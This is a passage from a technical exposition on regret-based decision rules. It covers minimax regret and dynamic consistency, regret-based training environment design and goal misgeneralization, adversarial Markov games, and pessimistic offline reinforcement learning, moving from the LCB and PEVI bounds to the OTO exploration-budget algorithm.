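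Halpern and Leung's remedy is to keep lost opportunities in the comparison. If the student still measures regret against studying on both days, the largest regret on day two remains 4 for studying and 6 for not studying, so the student studies. They prove that this prevents reversals as long as no new information arrives. If it does, the agent's beliefs must also satisfy a certain condition. Maximin agents can also reverse their plans after new information, as in the example of the two coins.

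Amartya Sen answered objections like Chernoff's by arguing that such axioms cannot be judged apart from the context of a decision. Manski argues that what matters is whether letting a choice depend on the other available options reduces welfare. He points out that when the minimax-regret choice is unique, no other option is at least as good in every environment and better in some.

### Rules that look wrong once the data arrive

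A minimax-regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible regret as judged before a trial, can recommend a strange choice afterwards. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, discuss an example from Stoye in which a fair coin toss assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old or a new treatment, both with unknown success rates. The old treatment works for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The rule subtracts each treatment's failures from its successes, which gives 100 for the old treatment and 98 for the new one. It picks the higher number, so it recommends the old treatment, even though the new one's observed success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 2 points.

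The rule is optimised for cases where the treatments are hard to tell apart. Lim and Park show that under every least favourable prior for this trial, the treatments differ by about 2.3 percentage points, a difference the data have all but ruled out. The example is extreme, since a fair coin would essentially never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in their simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule still has a non-negligible chance of keeping the old treatment when a standard test favours the new one, especially if success rates are near 0 or 1.

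Minimax regret can also ignore relevant data. In another of Lim and Park's examples, a policymaker has two studies from different populations, each with a standard error of 1. The policy's effect in the target population may differ by up to 2 from its effect in the first study's population, and by up to 1 from its effect in the second's. The first study estimates an effect of 5 and the second −0.05. The first result suggests a benefit even after a generous allowance for error and for the difference between populations, but the minimax-regret rule uses only the second study and rejects the policy.

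Lim and Park propose choosing the rule that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\left[\max_{\theta\in\hat\Theta(z)} r(\delta(z),\theta)\right],$$

where $z$ is the data, $\hat\Theta(z)$ is the set of possibilities the agent will take seriously after seeing $z$, such as a confidence region, and $r$ is the regret of the resulting action. The agent then has no reason to abandon its rule later. The price is that it needs a probability distribution $\mu$ over the data, which Savage's criterion does not require.

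### Regret as a way to choose training environments

Developers can also use regret to choose an agent's training environments, or "levels". Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced this approach, called regret-based environment design, in 2020 with a method named PAIRED. An adversary generates levels to maximise the agent's regret, while the agent learns to reduce it. PAIRED estimates regret by training a second agent on the same levels and comparing the two agents' rewards. An adversary that minimised the agent's reward could keep generating mazes with no route to the goal. No policy can reach the goal in these mazes, so the agent has no regret, and choosing them does not help an adversary that maximises regret.

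Levels where every policy has high regret cause a different problem. Suppose nature can give the agent either the ten-round problem or a single guess about a hidden coin, with a prize of 10 for a correct answer. An agent that knew the coin would win 10, while guessing at random wins 5 on average, so every policy's largest regret is at least 5. None of the three policies in the ten-round problem has a regret above 4.0, so an agent that always pulls A satisfies minimax regret as well as one that tries B.

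In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) show that minimax-regret training can stall. Once the agent has reduced its largest regret as far as possible, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, even if it could still improve on others. They define a stricter criterion that keeps the minimax-regret guarantee but also requires good performance on the other levels. In their experiments, an algorithm based on this criterion keeps learning after ordinary minimax-regret training has stalled.

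Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, test whether regret can prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. In one environment, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. A policy that always heads for that corner does well in most training levels but fails if the cheese is elsewhere after training.

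If the cheese is outside the corner in only 1 per cent of training levels and the reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, ignoring those levels lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average can therefore produce a policy that always heads for the corner. Training for minimax regret to within the same margin prevents this. Since the policy can see the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level, so the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 on each level, however common the level becomes after training. The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level.

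In the experiments, agents trained on a fixed mix of levels failed in the corner maze unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese outside the corner. All the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent. The most flexible adversary, which edited existing levels and had access to exact regrets, worked in all three environments at every positive share of such levels tested, down to 0.001 per cent.

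Developers usually don't know the best achievable reward, which they need to calculate exact regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also estimated regret using the highest reward the agent had earned on each level. In an environment where the agent collects keys to open chests, the flexible adversary with this estimate did worse than training on a fixed mix of levels. High rewards were hard to reach by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimate missed much of the regret. Choosing levels by regret can thus run into the original exploration problem, because the regret of an agent that has never found the better option appears to be zero.

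### The benchmark when nature can adapt

So far, each environment has had a fixed best policy to compare the agent with. If nature can change its behaviour in response to the agent, one common benchmark is the best single policy in hindsight. Over $N$ episodes, with nature using policy $\nu_j$ and the agent using $\pi_j$ in episode $j$, this regret is

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(V^{\pi}_{\nu_j}-V^{\pi_j}_{\nu_j}\right).$$

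This is a reasonable standard for bandits. Kosoy notes that even when rewards change adversarially, an agent choosing among $k$ arms can keep its regret against the best fixed arm to the order of $\sqrt{kN}$, the same order as in an ordinary bandit.

Longer episodes make the problem much harder. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, study Markov decision processes with an opponent whose actions the agent cannot see. For episodes of $H$ steps, they construct games in which the worst-case regret of every algorithm is at least of the order

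$$\min\left(\sqrt{2^H N},\ N\right).$$

The construction works like a combination lock. The agent chooses one of two actions at each step and gets the high reward only if every choice follows a secret combination of $H$ bits. The opponent randomly changes which state comes next on the correct path, so the agent cannot tell from its observations whether it has made a mistake. It learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded, as if it were facing a bandit with $2^H$ arms. With 20 steps there are about a million combinations. Regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been on the order of a million, because the best policy in hindsight uses the correct combination from the first episode.

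Seeing the opponent's policy after each episode does not always help. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) describes a game in which the agent earns a reward only by matching the opponent's final action. The opponent picks a new random policy for each episode, so the agent is right half the time. But the opponent's earlier actions almost always differ between episodes, so a policy chosen in hindsight can use them to identify the episode and play the correct final action, which no agent could have predicted. Regret against this policy is at least of the order of $\min(N, 2^H)$.

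Regret against the maximin value avoids this difficulty by asking only for what an informed agent could have guaranteed. Tian and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret against this benchmark grows roughly as $N^{2/3}$. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cite their impossibility result as a reason for using the maximin benchmark. If $M(a)$ is the credal set for action $a$ under hypothesis $M$, they define regret over $n$ rounds as

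$$R_n(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\left(n\max_a\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(a,x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}r(A_t,X_t)\right]\right).$$

Here $\theta$ is nature's strategy, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. $\theta\models M$ means that $\theta$ always picks a distribution that $M$ allows.

An agent that fails to explore can still incur regret under this benchmark. If B is good, it guarantees 0.7 per round, so always pulling A loses at least 0.2 per round. But an agent can also miss rewards without incurring regret. If A paid 0.8, an agent that always pulled A would have no regret under the hypothesis that B is good, even if B would have paid 0.9 in every round. Appel and Kosoy point out that adding more precise hypotheses can recover some of the missed reward. For example, to keep its regret low under an added hypothesis that B always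 pays 0.9 on average, the agent must pull B often enough to benefit when that hypothesis is true.

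## Why pessimism helps when the data are fixed

Exploration is useful only if the agent can later act on what it learns. In offline learning, the agent uses a fixed dataset, such as medical records or logs of human driving, to choose a policy, and it gets no further data. The policy that produced the dataset, called the logging policy, has already determined how many samples there are of each option.

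Suppose a dataset holds 100 samples of arm 1, with an average reward of 0.6, and two samples of arm 2, with an average of 0.9. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. For $k$ arms and an error probability $\delta$, Sentenac and colleagues give an arm with $m_a$ samples the range

$$\hat\mu_a \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{2m_a}}.$$

With two arms and $\delta = 0.05$, the ranges are as follows.

| Arm | Samples | Average | Lower end | Upper end |
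|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.90 | −0.06 | 1.86 |

LCB picks arm 1, while UCB and the greedy rule pick arm 2. Arm 2's range includes every mean from 0 to 1, so we learn almost nothing about its mean from two samples. If the agent could keep playing, arm 2 would be a reasonable choice, because a few more pulls would show whether its high average was luck. But an offline agent that picks arm 2 has to keep it, however badly the arm performs.

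### Choosing the luckiest estimate

Each arm's average is correct in expectation, but the highest of several averages tends to be too high, because picking the highest favours arms whose errors happen to be positive. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) show that a rule that picks the highest average can choose a poor arm when some arms have few samples.

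Suppose ten arms each have a true mean of 0 and normally distributed rewards with variance one. Nine arms have 100 samples each, and the tenth has only one. The highest of the nine well-measured averages is usually about 0.15. The single sample exceeds that about 44 per cent of the time, and when it does, it overstates the tenth arm's mean by about 0.9 on average. Even if the tenth arm's true mean were −0.5, the greedy rule would pick it about a quarter of the time.

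This bias is usually called the optimizer's curse. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) point out in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* that unbiased estimates do not prevent it. With limited data, the agent can reduce the bias in the maximum only by using estimates that are deliberately too low.

Offline, no later data will correct the estimates, so optimism loses its main advantage. A short proof shows what LCB gains. Let $b_a$ be half the width of arm $a$'s range, let $a^*$ be the best arm and let $\hat a$ be the arm LCB picks. If every range contains the true mean, then

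$$\mu_{\hat a} \;\ge\; \hat\mu_{\hat a} - b_{\hat a} \;\ge\; \hat\mu_{a^*} - b_{a^*} \;\ge\; \mu^* - 2b_{a^*}.$$

LCB therefore loses at most $2b_{a^*}$, which depends only on how well the data measure the best arm. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe this inequality as folklore and note that proofs about UCB use the same logic. For UCB, the matching bound is $2b_{\hat a}$, which depends on the arm it picks. Offline, that arm's range never narrows, and UCB tends to pick arms with wide ranges. In the example, twice the half-width is 0.27 for arm 1 and 1.92 for arm 2, so UCB's bound is useless, and LCB's is too if arm 2 is the better arm.

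### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues extend LCB to Markov decision processes with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration (PEVI). Each episode has $H$ steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Like UCBVI, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, but it subtracts a penalty where UCBVI adds a bonus. Starting from $\hat V_{H+1} = 0$, it computes for $h = H, \dots, 1$

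$$\hat Q_h(s,a) = \hat r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \Gamma_h(s,a), \qquad \hat V_h(s) = \max_a \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

Here $\hat r_h$ and $\hat P_h$ are the rewards and transition probabilities estimated from the data. The algorithm clips $\hat Q_h$ to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, the most reward the agent could still earn. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in each state.

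The penalty $\Gamma_h$ must be large enough to cover the estimation error for every state, action and step at once, with high probability. With finitely many states and actions, a penalty that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of samples is enough. Methods that train neural networks on fixed data use related penalties.

In a two-step problem, penalties on later states also lower the value of the actions that lead to them. Suppose going left leads to a state whose only action had an average reward of 0.6 over 100 visits, and going right leads to one whose only action averaged 0.9 over two. The first step gives no reward. With the half-widths from the table as penalties, the two later states have values of 0.46 and 0. Subtracting the same penalties again at the first step gives left a value of 0.33 and right a value of 0. Without penalties, the values would be 0.6 and 0.9, and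 the agent would go right instead.

### Where the loss comes from

To analyse the algorithm, Jin and colleagues define the error in each estimate as

$$e_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P_h(s' \mid s,a)\,\hat V_{h+1}(s') - \hat Q_h(s,a).$$

It is positive when $\hat Q_h$ is too low, given the values assigned to the next states. For the learned policy $\hat\pi$ and the optimal policy $\pi^*$, the loss then splits exactly into three parts:

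$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = \underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,\pi^*)-\hat Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

Spurious correlation arises because the agent uses the same data to estimate values and to choose its policy, so it tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Intrinsic uncertainty concerns errors along the optimal policy's path, which doesn't depend on the data and so doesn't favor overestimated actions. Optimization error is zero or negative if the learned policy always takes the action with the highest estimate.

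In the two-arm dataset, suppose the true means are 0.6 for arm 1 and 0.5 for arm 2.

| Part of the loss | Greedy (picks arm 2) | LCB (picks arm 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0 | 0.14 |
| Optimization error | −0.30 | 0 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0 |

The greedy rule's loss comes entirely from believing that arm 2 is worth 0.9. Once the agent subtracts a penalty at least as large as any estimation error, no $\hat Q_h$ can be too high, so spurious correlation can no longer add to the loss. In exchange, an estimate may be too low by as much as twice the penalty, once for the original error and once for the subtraction. This increases intrinsic uncertainty, but only along the optimal policy's path:

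$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The bound therefore depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy, meaning how well they sample the states and actions that this policy would visit. The algorithm avoids an inferior action with few samples because the penalty is large, and one with many samples because the estimate is accurate. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which policy is optimal. The same proof works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the agent also does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well.

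The learned policy can be much better than the logging policy. If the logging policy takes a bad action in 90 per cent of 10,000 episodes and the best action in the rest, the dataset still has 1,000 samples of the best action. The experimenter may even have changed the logging policy in response to earlier results, because the theorem only requires that the data come from the same decision process in which the agent will act.

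Jin and colleagues also prove a lower bound for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. For any algorithm, some problem and dataset make its expected loss at least a constant fraction of the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path. PEVI matches this bound up to factors that depend on the number of features and the horizon.

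### Measuring coverage

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, summarise coverage in a single number,

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\rho(s,a)},$$

where $d^*(s,a)$ is how often the optimal policy visits a state–action pair and $\rho(s,a)$ is that pair's share of the data. If an expert who always acts optimally produced the data, $C^*$ is 1. It grows as the data contain less of what the optimal policy would do, and it is infinite if they omit something that policy needs.

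In a bandit with $N$ samples, LCB's loss is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the sample shares in the two-arm dataset match the logging policy's probabilities, $C^*$ is 1.02 if arm 1 is best and 51 if arm 2 is best. The formula gives 0.10 and 0.71 respectively, each equal to one over the square root of the best arm's sample count.

Contextual bandits show the change from expert to broad data more clearly. In these problems the agent sees a context, such as a patient's symptoms, before it picks an arm, and the best arm may depend on the context. With $S \ge 2$ contexts, LCB's loss is at most of the order

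$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N}.$$

For ten contexts and 10,000 samples, the formula gives these values, again without constants and logarithms:

| Data | $C^*$ | Order of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 1 | 0.001 |
| Nearly expert | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| Best arm chosen half the time | 2 | 0.033 |
| Five arms chosen equally often | 5 | 0.064 |

The loss shrinks as $1/N$ with expert data and as $1/\sqrt N$ with broad data. An agent that copies the expert can go wrong only in contexts missing from the data, which make up at most about $S/N$ of later cases. LCB achieves the same rate without knowing that the data came from an expert, and Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the formula in the worst case. For Markov decision processes, their upper and lower bounds do not quite match, but they conjecture that LCB is optimal there too.

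An agent with near-expert data can sometimes do better without pessimism. If the logging policy in an ordinary bandit picks the best arm more than half the time, the agent can ignore the rewards and choose the arm with the most samples. With 1,000 samples from a policy that picks the best arm 60 per cent of the time, the chance that some other arm has the most is on the order of one in a billion, while LCB guarantees only an expected reward within about 0.04 of the best arm's. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that LCB cannot match the best rate for both near-expert and poorer data unless the agent knows which kind it has. But choosing the most common arm works only if the logging policy was good, and the agent cannot confirm that from the sample counts.

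### When one rare state dominates

Because $C^*$ is the largest ratio over all states and actions, a single poorly covered action can determine it. If the optimal policy takes an action in 1 per cent of episodes but that action appears in only 0.01 per cent of the data, the ratio is 100. If that is the largest ratio, the factor $\sqrt{C^*}$ makes the bound ten times larger than it would be with $C^* = 1$.

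Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, give a bound that adds up the uncertainty action by action. With $N$ episodes, its main term is of the order

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d^*_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}\left(r_h + V^*_{h+1} \mid s,a\right)}{N\,\rho_h(s,a)}}.$$

The rare action now contributes no more than an equally variable action that both policies always take, since $0.01/\sqrt{0.0001} = 1$. The variance appears because Yin and Wang base the penalty on how much outcomes varied in the data, while a simpler penalty is set as if they could vary anywhere from 0 to $H$. If rewards and transitions are deterministic, the main term disappears and only a smaller term proportional to $1/N$ remains.

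They also prove a lower bound for each individual problem, though it is smaller than the upper bound by a factor that depends on the horizon and the rarest action in the data. The lower bound requires the algorithm to do well on both the given problem and one alternative, which excludes policies that are optimal only by luck.

If the data omit something the optimal policy needs, more data from the same logging policy will not help. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who only ever uses one treatment. Their algorithm treats an action with no data as leading to a state with no further rewards, and the bound includes a constant term for the expected number of steps the optimal policy would spend outside the data. If that policy has a 20 per cent chance of taking an unrecorded action at the third of ten steps, the term is $0.2 \times 8 = 1.6$, however many episodes are recorded.

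### Where optimism does equally well

In the ten-round problem, suppose the agent has to commit to one arm for all ten rounds using a log that contains no pulls of B. It can no longer try B once and switch. LCB picks A and UCB picks B, yet both choices have the same largest regret, 4.0. (A single logged pull of B would reveal its kind, and both rules would then choose correctly.)

Xiao and colleagues prove that a similar tie holds for offline bandits in general. They study rules that pick the arm with the highest value of

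$$\hat\mu_a + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{m_a}},$$

which covers UCB when $\alpha$ is positive, the greedy rule when it is zero and LCB when it is negative. Regret here is the gap between the best arm's mean and the expected mean of the arm the agent picks. With the sample counts fixed, any $\alpha$ within a suitable range, positive or negative, keeps the largest regret to the order of $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ up to logarithms, where $m_{\min}$ is the smallest number of samples on any arm. No algorithm can do better than $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ by more than a constant factor. An optimist does badly when the least-sampled arm is poor and a pessimist does badly when it is excellent, and the worst case includes both possibilities.

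The rules differ on particular problems. If $\Delta_a$ is the gap between the best mean and arm $a$'s mean, the regret bounds are

$$\text{LCB:}\ \min_a\left(\Delta_a + \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{m_a}}\right)+\delta, \qquad \text{UCB:}\ \min_a\left(\Delta_a + \max_{c\,\text{ worse than }a}\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(k/\delta)}{m_c}}\right)+\delta.$$

LCB needs many samples of only one good arm, whereas UCB needs many samples of every arm worse than some good arm so that it can rule them out. If the logging policy played only bad arms, UCB does better because it picks a good arm that the policy never played.

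LCB's requirement is usually easier to meet. Suppose five of ten arms, chosen at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one sample each. LCB's bound is then lower than UCB's in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. With two arms and data on only one of them, the figure is only 50 per cent. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of actual regret. The comparison assumes that an arm's quality did not affect how often the logging policy chose it. A competent logging policy would favour good arms, which would give LCB a greater advantage.

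In online learning, the Lai–Robbins bound sets a standard for each problem, and a single algorithm can meet that standard on every problem. Xiao and colleagues prove that no such algorithm exists offline. With two arms, a rule that favours arm 1 does very well when arm 1 is better and poorly when the arms are swapped, while the reverse is true of a rule that favours arm 2. Both rules can still have near-optimal worst-case regret. Any single algorithm must therefore do far worse than one of these rules on some problem, and the ratio between their regrets grows without limit as the dataset grows.

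Xiao and colleagues distinguish between the rules by dividing each rule's regret by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's mean when that arm is already known. LCB is nearly optimal by this measure, while the ratios for UCB and the greedy rule can grow without limit. The division gives more weight to losses when the best arm's mean can be estimated accurately from the data, which is where LCB does well. They therefore present the result as a characterisation of pessimism, not as proof that every offline agent should be pessimistic.

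This also explains why their findings do not contradict the earlier optimality results. Jin and colleagues likewise measure loss against the uncertainty about the optimal policy, and Rashidinejad and colleagues hold $C^*$ fixed when they look for the worst case. Both criteria reward performing well when the data cover good behaviour, which plain worst-case regret does not do. Worst-case regret can even be lower for the less-sampled arm. If arm 1 in the two-arm dataset had averaged 0.4 instead of 0.6, its range would be 0.26 to 0.54. Choosing arm 1 could then lose up to 0.74, and choosing arm 2 up to 0.54, but LCB would still pick arm 1.

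### Doing no worse than the logging policy

An organisation replacing a policy it already uses may care more about not making things worse than about finding the best arm. Sentenac and colleagues therefore also measure regret against the logging policy. If that policy picks each arm in proportion to its share of the $m$ samples, the policy's mean reward is $\mu_0 = \sum_a (m_a/m)\mu_a$.

LCB does well by this measure because the highest lower bound cannot be less than a weighted average of all the lower bounds. If the weights are the sample shares, the average falls below $\mu_0$ by at most the weighted average of the arms' full widths. Arms with wide ranges have few samples and so carry little weight. Without constants and logarithms, the bounds for a single choice are

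$$\text{LCB:}\ \frac{\sum_a\sqrt{m_a}}{m}, \qquad\qquad \text{UCB:}\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{m_{\min}}}.$$

For 100 and 2 samples, these are 0.11 and 0.71. For 51 samples of each arm, both are 0.14. UCB's bound is of the right order in general, because UCB picks the least-sampled arm with a constant probability when that arm is slightly worse than the others. Pessimism therefore has an advantage here only if the data are unbalanced.

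Sentenac and colleagues also describe relative pessimism, which Xie and co-authors and Cheng and co-authors developed in 2022. The basic idea is to choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, which may be the logging policy:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\left(V^\pi_\nu - V^{\text{log}}_\nu\right).$$

The logging policy scores zero in every environment, so the maximum is at least zero. If the set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the true environment, the chosen policy is at least as good as the logging policy, however large the set is.

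Relative pessimism can be more conservative than LCB. In the two-arm dataset, the logging policy picks arm 2 about 2 per cent of the time. Either arm could be better, so any change to this mix could reduce the reward, and relative pessimism leaves it unchanged. LCB drops arm 2 and could lose about 0.01 per round if arm 2 is much better.

### Deriving the penalty from robust optimization

The penalties so far come from confidence intervals that the designer chooses. Li and colleagues start instead from a limit on how often an estimate may turn out too high. They study long-run average reward in a Markov decision process, where the data may be a single run under an unknown logging policy. Their estimate for a policy $\pi$ is its worst average reward over every transition model $P$ that fits the data closely enough:

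$$\hat V(\pi) = \min_{P:\,D(\hat\theta\,\|\,P)\le\rho} V_P(\pi).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ records how often each combination of state, action and next state occurred, and $D$ is a form of relative entropy that measures how poorly $P$ fits those frequencies. The probability that the estimate exceeds the true reward falls roughly as $e^{-\rho T}$ after $T$ recorded steps. With $\rho = 0.005$ and 1,000 steps, the probability is on the order of 0.7 per cent. Li and colleagues prove that, for long datasets, no other estimator whose error probability falls at least this fast is less conservative. The tolerance for error therefore determines how pessimistic the estimate must be.

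With the same error probabilities as before, a version of this rule for single arms gives lower bounds of 0.46 and 0.09 in the two-arm dataset, compared with LCB's 0.46 and −0.06. The choice is still arm 1, but the bound for arm 2 is now a possible reward.

The worst case is hard to calculate for larger problems because one model has to account for all the data together, so it cannot be worked out state by state. Finding it is NP-hard in general, and the running time of Li and colleagues' method grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. In their experiments on standard test problems, the method still compared well with leading alternatives.

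Xiao and colleagues' result shows how to avoid forecasting too high a reward, which is a different aim from choosing the arm with the least regret. Subtracting the same large amount from every average would also prevent disappointment, but the greedy rule would still choose the same arm. An agent could even pick arm 2 by UCB and report a suitably cautious forecast of 0.09, and the worst-case analysis would not rule out that choice.

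## Moving from pessimism to optimism with an exploration budget

Many agents start with a dataset and then act for $n$ rounds. If $n$ is 1, the problem is offline and exploring is pointless, but if $n$ is a million, the agent has enough rounds to test every arm. Sentenac and colleagues study the cases in between, measuring regret against both the best arm and the logging policy.

### Which rule wins at which horizon

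As before, there are $k$ arms and $m$ samples, with $m_a$ from arm $a$ and $m_{\min}$ from the least-sampled arm. UCB's worst-case regret against the best arm is of order $1/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ for a single round and $\sqrt{kn}$ over $n \ge m$ rounds. LCB's is of order $n/\sqrt{m_{\min}}$ for every $n$. Against the logging policy, LCB's regret is at most about $n\sum_a\sqrt{m_a}/m$, and UCB's is no larger than its regret against the best arm.

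The table gives the values of these formulas, without constants and logarithms, for 20 arms and 2,000 samples. The skewed dataset has 1,000 samples of each of two arms and none of the other 18. The balanced dataset has 100 samples of every arm.

| Data | Rounds | UCB against best arm | LCB against best arm | UCB against logging policy | LCB against logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
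| Skewed | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 | 63 |
| Skewed | 200,000 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 6,300 |
| Balanced | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Balanced | 200,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

With skewed data and one round, UCB picks an arm that nobody has tried, while LCB picks one of the two familiar arms. After 2,000 rounds, LCB still has the better guarantee against the logging policy, but UCB has the better one against the best arm. After 200,000 rounds, UCB has the better guarantee against both. With balanced data, all the confidence intervals have the same width, so both rules start with the arm that has the highest average, and UCB's guarantees are at least as good as LCB's at every horizon.

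No algorithm can improve much on UCB's worst case against the best arm. For any group $J$ of arms, containing $|J|$ of them, the largest expected regret is at least

$$\frac{n}{31}\sqrt{\frac{|J|}{n-1+\sum_{a\in J}m_a}}.$$

If $J$ is the set of 18 untested arms in the skewed dataset, the sum is zero, and the bound is the same as if the agent had no data. The thousands of samples on other arms don't help the agent find out whether one of these 18 is better.

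### Paying for exploration out of a budget

Sentenac and colleagues combine the two rules in an algorithm called OTO, for "offline to online". In each round it calculates a budget, then plays UCB if the budget is positive and LCB otherwise. They took the idea from conservative bandits, in which an agent may explore only if its total reward stays close to that of a known safe option.

In the ten-round problem, the safe option A yields 0.5 per round. Suppose the designer will accept an average loss of up to $c$ per round, which sets the benchmark at $0.5-c$. In the worst case, a first pull of B yields 0.1, which is $0.4-c$ below the benchmark. Pulling A in the other nine rounds would yield $9c$ more than the benchmark. The agent tries B if this gain exceeds the shortfall, which happens when $c$ is above 0.04. A maximin agent corresponds to $c=0$ and never tries B. With a thousand rounds, a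 $c$ just above 0.0004 would be enough.

In OTO, the dataset determines the size of the allowance. The algorithm first computes

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_a\sqrt{m_a}}{m}\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}, \qquad \gamma = \max_a L_a(0) - \alpha\beta.$$

If the confidence intervals hold, $\beta$ is the most LCB can lose per round against the logging policy. $L_a(0)$ is arm $a$'s lower bound from the dataset alone, and $\gamma$ is the safe benchmark. The designer chooses $\alpha$, which sets how far the benchmark lies below LCB's guarantee.

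In round $t$, let $a_t$ be the arm UCB would pick. Let $N_a$ be the number of times the agent has already pulled arm $a$ on UCB's advice, and $\ell$ the number of rounds in which it has played LCB. The budget is

$$B_t = \sum_a N_a\big(L_a(t)-\gamma\big) + \big(L_{a_t}(t)-\gamma\big) + (\ell+n-t)\,\alpha\beta.$$

The first part is a cautious estimate of what past exploration has gained or lost relative to the benchmark. It improves if an explored arm turns out well, because the arm's lower bound rises. The second part is the worst the agent expects from exploring now. The third part adds $\alpha\beta$ for every LCB round so far and for every round still to come, since an LCB round beats the benchmark by at least that much. Because future rounds count, OTO can explore before it has gained anything over the benchmark.

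If $\alpha$ is zero, the budget is never positive and OTO is simply LCB. A large $\alpha$ makes it behave like UCB.

When the agent doesn't know $n$, it uses a provisional horizon that starts at 2 and doubles each time the round number passes it. Each doubling adds credit and may start a new burst of exploration.

### The dataset with 100 and 2 samples

In the two-arm dataset, LCB picks arm 1, which has 100 samples, and UCB picks arm 2, which has two. With $\delta=0.05$, the arms' lower bounds are 0.464 and −0.060. The formula gives $\beta=0.304$, so with $\alpha=0.1$ each LCB round is worth 0.0304 and the benchmark is 0.434. In the first round nothing has happened yet, and the budget is

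$$B_1 = (-0.060-0.434) + 0.0304\,(n-1).$$

This is −0.008 for 17 rounds and +0.023 for 18. An agent deployed for 17 rounds or fewer therefore starts with arm 1, and one deployed for longer starts with arm 2. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 moves the threshold to 173 rounds, and setting $\alpha$ to 1 moves it to two.

With 18 rounds, the budget allows only one pull of arm 2. Even if that pull gives a reward of 1, arm 2's lower bound rises only to 0.149, and the budget for a second pull is −0.08. LCB rounds don't replenish the budget, because it already counts their future credits, so the agent pulls arm 1 for the remaining 17 rounds. With 25 rounds, the budget would stay positive throughout if arm 2 gave a reward of 0.9 every time. If the first pull of arm 2 gave 0, the agent would go back to arm 1 and stay there.

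An agent that does not know the horizon pulls arm 1 for 16 rounds. In round 17 the provisional horizon doubles to 32, which makes the budget positive, so the agent tries arm 2.

These figures still use $\delta=0.05$, the value for a single offline choice. OTO's guarantee can fail with probability up to $2n\delta$, so a longer deployment needs a smaller $\delta$. With $\delta=1/n^2$, as in the experiments, the threshold becomes 20 rounds.

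### What the theorem guarantees

With probability at least $1-2n\delta$, the regret of OTO with a known horizon satisfies

$$R_n^{\text{log}} \le n(1+\alpha)\beta, \qquad R_n \le \sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\Delta_a\left(\frac{4\ln(k/\delta)}{\Delta_a^2}-m_a\right)_{+} + \frac{12k\ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha\beta} + k.$$

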